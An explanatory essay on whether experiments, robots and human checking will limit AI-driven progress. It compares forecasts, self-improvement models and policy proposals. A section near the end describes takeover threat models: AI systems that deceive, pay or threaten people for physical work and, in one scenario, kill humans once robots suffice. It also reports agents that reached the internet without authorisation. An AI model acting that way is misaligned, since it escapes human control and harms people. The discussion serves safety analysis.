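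The disagreement depends on an assumption about whether AI can do the checking. Restrepo treats checking as one more task with a finite α. Catalini and colleagues assume that only people can do some kinds of work, including steering and checking, so in their model people necessarily limit useful growth. They don't show that this work will always require people. They call the human advantage "precarious" and expect the ability to check AI to become concentrated in an ever smaller group of experts.

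The supply of those experts may shrink too. Scientists and engineers usually learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work for years. If AI does the routine work, fewer people will get that training. Binder's suggestion that displaced workers could do the last human tasks has the same problem.

Catalini and colleagues argue that similar models have similar blind spots, which limits how well AI can replace humans in checking AI's work. Suppose an AI gets one result in 100 wrong. If a checker with different weaknesses catches nine out of ten of those errors, one result in 1,000 is still wrong. If the checker shares the first AI's blind spots and catches only half, one in 200 is still wrong, and adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps.

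Shared blind spots are a good argument against relying on copies of one model, but a weaker one for relying on people, because human experts have them too, sometimes for generations. Reed and colleagues recommend using different models for the work and the checking, and hiding the first agent's reasoning from the second. In experimental science, the best check is often another experiment, and a battery that doesn't hold its charge will fail the test whether a person or a machine runs it.

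People have a stronger reason to keep checking when they aren't sure that an AI is trying to do what they asked. It would be odd to settle that by asking another AI they trust no more than the first. This is a reason people should keep checking, but technology could still advance if they stopped. Catalini and colleagues worry about this scenario, in which companies go on deploying AI that nobody has checked.

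### Responsibility and consent

If an AI designs a bridge and it collapses, someone has to be held responsible. Catalini and colleagues expect doctors and engineers to increasingly earn their living by checking AI's work and taking responsibility for it. Current rules often require a person. For example, Reed and colleagues note that most journals accept only human authors.

But responsibility doesn't always require much human work. A company can be liable for its AI's mistakes, and an insurer can cover the losses without anyone reading each design, provided it knows roughly how often designs fail. Governments could still require a qualified person to approve every bridge, and might be wise to. That would noticeably slow construction only if the engineers studied the designs instead of just signing them. Either way, a government could change the rule, so progress depends on human responsibility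 only as long as people insist on it.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that clinical trials are impossible without human volunteers. Better AI could make volunteers harder to find, because treatments tailored to small groups of patients leave fewer eligible people for each trial. Ethical rules also allow doctors to assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are unsure which is better. If doctors came to trust an AI's predictions before a trial had confirmed them, those rules might prevent the trial.

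Of all the reasons research needs people, drug testing is the hardest to avoid. Someone has to be the first to take a new drug, and a simulation good enough to replace that person would itself need testing against real patients. Without volunteers, progress in proven treatments would largely stop, though mathematics and battery design could continue. But volunteers contribute their bodies and consent more than their labour. They need no scientific training, and the rentosertib trial needs only 320 of them.

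### Buyers who want a person

Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" will protect many jobs. He asks whether patients would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best ones, knew them perfectly and never got tired, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, enough computing power can make up for that lack.

This is persuasive for medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but much less so for sport. People still watch sprinters, even though a motorbike is faster. Catalini and colleagues expect inefficiency itself to become a selling point, so that people pay extra for a hand-knitted scarf because someone spent hours on it.

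Restrepo predicts that labour's share of income will fall to zero, but a preference for things made or done by people, such as hand-knitted scarves and running races, could prevent this. If people always spent a tenth of their money on things that only humans can provide, the providers would receive about a tenth of all income, however rich the economy became. By Restrepo's definition, running races would count as a bottleneck, because its price would rise without limit, even though technology could advance without it.

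Thompson and colleagues trace this problem to Restrepo's use of a single formula for what the economy can produce and what people enjoy, which assumes that doubling every input doubles the result. But as people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment. The prediction that growth won't need people is therefore more secure than the prediction that they will earn almost none of the income it generates.

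### Growth, pay and jobs

A nurse who comforts a dying patient does something valuable, whether or not the economy would grow without her. But she can do it as a job only if somebody is willing and able to pay her a wage she can live on.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group will earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. They would move only if it paid better, so wages outside can't be lower on average. This argument works if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone would have to compete with machines for them, and might not be able to afford as much as before. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to make such resources more plentiful.

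Thompson and colleagues are more doubtful. The earlier result compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI gained enough political power, they might not have to pay workers what their work was worth.

Individual workers could lose badly even if the average wage rose. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if computing power is the main limit on automation. If the limit is software, a trade may suddenly lose its last human task. Until then, the workers who do that task could earn very high wages, because they are the bottleneck when everything else has become abundant.

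The Transmitter describes how machines took over spinning in Britain from the 1760s, decades before they took over weaving. Yarn became cheap, demand for weavers rose, and new people joined the trade. The boom ended when power looms arrived in the early 1800s. Experimental biologists could have the same experience if, as Forethought expects, AI first draws more people into laboratory work and robots later take it over.

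## What do forecasters and strategists expect?

Robots may eventually end a boom in laboratory work, as power looms ended the weavers' boom. Biologists will want to know whether that would take three years or thirty, but forecasters give very different answers, partly because they disagree about what AI will transform first.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, sorts the people who have thought most about this into two camps. One camp, with backgrounds mainly in mathematics, philosophy and computer science, expects AI to improve itself inside data centres over 3 to 12 months and to transform industry afterwards. The other camp, mostly economists, expects chips, robots and research to speed up together over 5 to 20 years. Both scenarios require robots in their later stages. Without them, 80,000 Hours argues, companies would stop buying chips once extra thinking was no longer worth the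 cost, perhaps because everyone already had the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking even minor decisions.

Another group, which includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubts that any of this will happen quickly.

### A century in a decade

In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse predict a century of technological progress within ten years of AI matching human researchers. They start from a standard growth model in which discoveries get harder over time and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. In that model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year, to produce that much progress.

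They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. Their conservative forecast is that AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. That leaves a thousandfold margin. (In one place they write ten billion instead of ten million, which doesn't fit with fivefold annual growth.)

The multiplication by ten is the weakest step because it works only if enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, there is a limit to how much research extra thinking can produce. At an elasticity of 0.8, the laboratory described earlier would do only 390 times as much research even with unlimited thinking and ten times as many experiments, which is still short of 600. A ten million-fold increase in thinking would therefore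 help such a field much less than the margin suggests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development least. They count progress as an average across fields, so it would still be tenfold if five fields out of ten went twenty times faster and the other five stopped. But the slow fields could limit the benefits of the fast ones, as in Benjamin Jones's "double bottleneck".

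MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly that governments won't be able to make decisions fast enough. The average pace of progress across fields matters less for this worry, because a few fast-moving fields could produce new weapons even if cancer research made no progress. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Amodei's forecast of a compressed century in biology is bolder than theirs in one respect, because biology is one of the fields that depend most on experiments.

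### The robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI takes over coding in early 2027 and is superhuman at nearly all cognitive labour by the end of the year.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the robots arrive in 2028. AI designs them very quickly, but the company still has to buy machinery and convert factories, which they identify as the bottleneck. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so they estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, output is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028. The American and Chinese governments help by creating special economic zones with little red tape.

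A million a month is 12 million a year, near the top of the range that Epoch AI considered plausible for humanoids by 2030. The scenario's total is a little less extreme than it looks, because it includes driverless vehicles and assembly-line machines. But the scenario allows only about six months between superhuman AI and an industry on that scale, and one delayed part could use up most of that time.

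In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace, robot production would reach a million a month in about spring 2030.

New evidence then led Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead to bring their forecasts for fully automated coding forward by about a year and a half. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Both updates rest almost entirely on evidence about software, so they are of very little help in judging whether a converted car factory could make a working robot.

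### Automating ordinary jobs

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree with the first camp about where growth comes from. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), they argue that research contributes less to growth than people suppose. They cite official American statistics in which private research and development accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Much of the rest comes from giving workers more and better equipment.

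They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks to a computer scientist. Many researchers operate equipment, handle materials and coordinate with other people. By the time AI can do all of that, it will also be able to do most other jobs. On this view, AI would spread through warehouses, offices and building sites at the same time as it took over research, rather than transforming the world through research alone. Growth would come mainly from the huge increase in the number of workers.

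The argument about growth statistics is weaker than the argument about jobs, because official figures for private research leave out a lot of what science contributes, including most of the benefit that one company's discovery brings to others. The argument about jobs is strong for biology and engineering but much weaker for AI research itself, where the experiments run on computers. Erdil and Barnett have a commercial interest in broad automation, since they later co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

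### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. It distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to use those products. Different things limit the speed of each. A hospital can't safely adopt a system until somebody has tested it on real patients, and companies have to reorganise before they gain much from AI.

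Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, once owners had redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their time controlling AI systems, by deciding what the systems should do and checking that they do it. They see this as partly a choice, because companies and governments can decide not to hand over control.

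Binder replies that the arrival of AI workers would resemble hiring skilled employees more than the spread of cars or trains, because an employer can give a capable worker a task without redesigning the building. He adds that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His argument works well for remote jobs, but for physical work, someone still has to build the robots, and hospitals still have to run their tests.

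### Hardware and the speed of AI research

Two papers from September 2026 address the narrower question of whether AI research could accelerate by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. An earlier version was already out in July. That month, two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, that they wanted to know whether to expect an acceleration.

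Their calculation is easiest to follow as a loop:

1. Suppose researchers make AI algorithms three times as efficient. On past trends, this raises the index by about seven points.
2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. Seven points therefore raise it about 1.9 times.
3. But discoveries get harder, and keeping up the same rate of progress from there takes about three times as much research effort.

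AI supplies 1.9 of the three, so progress slows unless the company adds more people or chips. If each point raised productivity by 15% instead of 9%, AI would supply all three. Above 15%, progress would accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and think the 9% figure has been rising.

The other paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has 22 authors, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they wrote it in a personal capacity for a programme at the University of Cambridge. Hinton and colleagues are more worried. A Chinese summary by 董, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives their central estimates of the returns to research as about 1.2 to 1.9, while Cunningham and colleagues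 assume 1. If these returns held up after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

If both papers mean the same thing by "returns", the gap between 1.2 and 1.9 is large enough to change the answer. With returns of 1.2, the third step of the loop needs about 2.5 times as much research effort, more than the 1.9 times that AI provides. With returns of 1.9, it needs only about 1.8 times as much, so AI already provides enough. The disagreement therefore depends on a number that outsiders have to estimate from patchy data. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the figures that would settle it, starting with how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research budgets.

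Both groups take physical limits seriously. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have depended on ever more computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may soon slow its growth. Hinton and colleagues accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They also say that technological breakthroughs could take time to have an effect because companies would first have to build supply chains, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026).

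Even a runaway acceleration in AI research might not speed up progress in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could become extraordinarily good at making training code run faster but hardly improve at mouse surgery, for example, because it lacks the data to learn it.

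### Definitions that hide the question

Hinton and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, it meant that technological progress in general would become more than ten times faster. About 53% of respondents gave this at least a 50% chance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. Only the survey's definition requires laboratories and factories to speed up, so readers can't tell from a headline that "experts expect an intelligence explosion" whether those experts expect physical work to get faster.

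Forecasts of AGI also leave open when robots will be able to do physical work. In April and May 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, but defined it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every *mainly non-physical* occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

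Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive. The stricter one requires a system that can use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The system must also pass a two-hour test of whether judges can tell it from a person, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems. The weaker question requires a system to pass a simpler conversation test, solve a language puzzle, score well on a school mathematics exam and play an old video game. In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stricter one.

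Nobody can say how much of the four-year gap is due to the model car, because the stricter question is also harder in almost every other respect. Building one model car would prove much less about robots than a year of reliable laboratory work would.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI in 2032 under a definition that includes a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expect it later, in 2050, even though their definition leaves robots out. The institute's standard is much higher, because AI has to beat nearly all professionals in *every* occupation it covers, and the two groups of forecasters are different people. So the definition of AGI matters, but whether it mentions physical work explains little of the difference between these dates.

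| Forecast | Date | Assumption about physical work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | March 2025 | It slows progress, but better experiments, simulation and later robots make up for much of this | A century of technology in under ten years, more likely than not, once AI matches human researchers |
| Erdil and Barnett | March 2025 | It is part of most research and most of the economy | Most of the gains come from automating ordinary jobs |
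| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Converted car factories build robots that AI designs | Robot production nears a million a month by mid-2028 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Real-world testing and reorganisation keep adoption slow | AI transforms the economy over decades |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Left out of the definition | AGI in 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |
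| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | July 2026 | A robot must assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | Shortages of chips, power and capital may slow AI | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, but possible soon |
| Hinton and colleagues | September 2026 | Hardware could limit the acceleration, and supply chains could delay its benefits | AI progress could become ten times faster about 1.5 years after full automation |

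### Forecasts that people can already check

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They extrapolated that AI would manage many month-long tasks within three to six years. Going from hour-long tasks to ones that take a working month requires between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years at that rate. A year later, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate the same increase takes less than three years, which makes the 2025 forecast look too cautious so far.

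Amodei's forecast about coding was too bold. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Stan reports that the share at Amodei's company, Anthropic, was over 80% fourteen months later. Amodei was wrong about the date but much closer than someone who had expected the share to stay in single digits, where it was in January 2025.

Sceptics have made mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

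Forecasts about robots have been much less accurate. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million self-driving taxis on the road within about a year. In June 2024 he told Tesla's shareholders that more than a thousand of its humanoid robots would be working at the company in 2025, but in January 2026 he said they weren't yet doing a material amount of work in its factories. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids will learn dexterity, has done better. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands wouldn't be generally available before 2030, and so far nothing has contradicted him.

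These examples are few, and they are an unfair sample because Musk sells robots and is known for optimistic timelines. They still suggest that someone who was right about AI and code shouldn't automatically be trusted about AI and factories.

### Why planners count experiments

Some strategists ask what a group with the first AGI could build before anyone else caught up. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have compared possible projects by how many physical experiments each needs, how long an experiment takes, how many can run at once, and how hard the equipment is to build and operate. They were looking for a technology that could end the most dangerous period, for example by preventing anyone from building an uncontrolled AI.

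The number of rounds of experiments a technology needs, and the length of each round, can matter more than how clever the AI is. For example, two technologies might both protect against a rival's weapons, but the first needs 12 rounds of two weeks each and the second needs three rounds of a year each. A group with a one-year lead and unlimited thinking could finish the first in under six months. The second would take three years, however many designs the group tested in each round, and the rival would have caught up long before then.

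The same questions help governments to judge threats. AI could shorten the warning time for a new computer virus to almost nothing, because developing one needs no laboratory. A new kind of missile still needs test flights, which satellites can detect. Others have time to respond when a technology requires many slow experiments and a large, visible site. Small, cheap equipment reduces that time, so better miniature laboratories would speed up medical research but also make secret weapons programmes easier.

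### When could AI act without people?

An AI system that seized control of a country this year would still rely on people to run the power stations, repair the cooling pumps and make replacement chips. Without their work, the system would stop running, perhaps within weeks. Strategists who worry about an AI takeover therefore watch for when robots can keep data centres and their suppliers running. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems cooperate with humans until they have enough robots, and in 2030 they kill the humans.

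On this reasoning, people could still switch AI off for as long as progress needs human physical labour. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because AI could pay, deceive or threaten people to get physical work done, and they might not know whom they were working for.

An AI that can't survive without people can still do great harm. Stan notes that Hinton and colleagues cite an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without authorisation, and no robot was involved. A person could use AI to start a pandemic, and a malfunctioning system might destroy the power grid it runs on. AI's dependence on human workers protects mainly against a lasting takeover by a system that plans ahead.

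### Which countries gain from an industrial lead

Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that with full automation this capacity would no longer depend on population. A small country with automated factories could produce more drones and shells than a much larger one without them. At his growth rate, output doubles every year, so a country that starts two years before its rival makes four times as much. If output doubles every three years instead, the same head start means making only about 1.6 times as much as the rival.

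A country's existing factories matter too. China's manufacturing output is roughly 1.6 times America's. If output doubled every year in both countries, China could start about eight months after America and still be level. China also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In a Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Such a government could probably clear land and approve power stations faster than a democracy, but it would need enough advanced chips, and the countries that make them might refuse to sell.

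Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's economic output could amount to a 30-year technological lead. That seems too strong. An economy growing at 2.3% a year does take about 30 years to double, but making twice as many of today's aircraft wouldn't give a country the aircraft of 2056. The country would have to put the extra output into research, some of which would take years of testing.

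The kind of acceleration also affects who benefits. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish acceleration from better software alone, from better software and chip designs, and from both of those plus more chip factories. One company could keep the gains from software alone largely to itself. The third kind needs mines, power stations and specialised machinery from many countries, which would give those countries bargaining power.

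### What citizens could lose

Binder thinks the same change would weaken people's power over their governments. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes and to fight, which has given citizens some power to demand things in return. If robots did the work and fought the wars, that need would disappear. He compares the result to countries whose rulers get their income from oil and can therefore ignore the public.

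Norway, an obvious counterexample, remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. This supports the recommendation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to set up safeguards against extreme concentrations of power before an intelligence explosion starts.

People who do physical work may keep their bargaining power longest, and might even gain some for a few years. If AI could do mental work cheaply while robots were still scarce, a strike by electricians or laboratory technicians could stop a very profitable industry. Programmers would have no such leverage. Physical workers' leverage might later weaken if AI could talk a newcomer through the job, because companies could then replace striking technicians more easily.

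### What each view recommends

People who think experiments will hold back progress want more places to run them. Google DeepMind proposes that public research bodies rent out bench space and machine time. It also wants governments to build automated laboratories that outside scientists can share, as they already share facilities at American national laboratories. It cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of such laboratories, and Britain's £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. These sums are tiny; the American one is about 0.01% of the more than $900 billion that the United States spends on research and development each year.

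Others want faster clinical trials. The writers Ruxandra Teslo and Willy Chertman have campaigned for "clinical trial abundance", meaning many more trials at a lower cost. Reformers often cite Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. Changes like this would be useful even if AI progress stalled, though they would help less with drugs that need years of follow-up.

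Those who expect an intelligence explosion put more effort into watching and slowing AI research. According to InfoCom, Hinton and colleagues want auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to stop dangerous experiments. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreements. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined that case and made 23 recommendations that they consider worthwhile even if the acceleration never comes.

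How urgently governments need to prepare depends on whether physical limits slow AI progress. If progress depends on building new chip factories and power stations, governments could watch the construction and react. If better software alone is enough, the acceleration could be nearly over before a parliament had debated it, so the rules would have to exist beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to keep data centres and chip supplies spread across several democratic countries, so that no single company or state controls them.

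Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which they think would create single points of failure and concentrate power. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where an attack would do its damage, such as having email providers filter fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. This makes sense if AI spreads slowly enough for defenders to keep up, which Hinton and colleagues doubt.

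Hardly anyone has proposed limiting how many robots companies may make. The closest efforts aim to protect jobs. The union for dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports it covers, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

There is also a safety argument for such a limit, because it would prolong the period in which AI needs people. Robot factories are large and need many parts, so inspectors could find them much more easily than a new algorithm. But the faster robots can multiply, the more tempted some country would be to ignore the limit. The limit would also slow research that depends on experiments, unless governments exempted laboratory robots.
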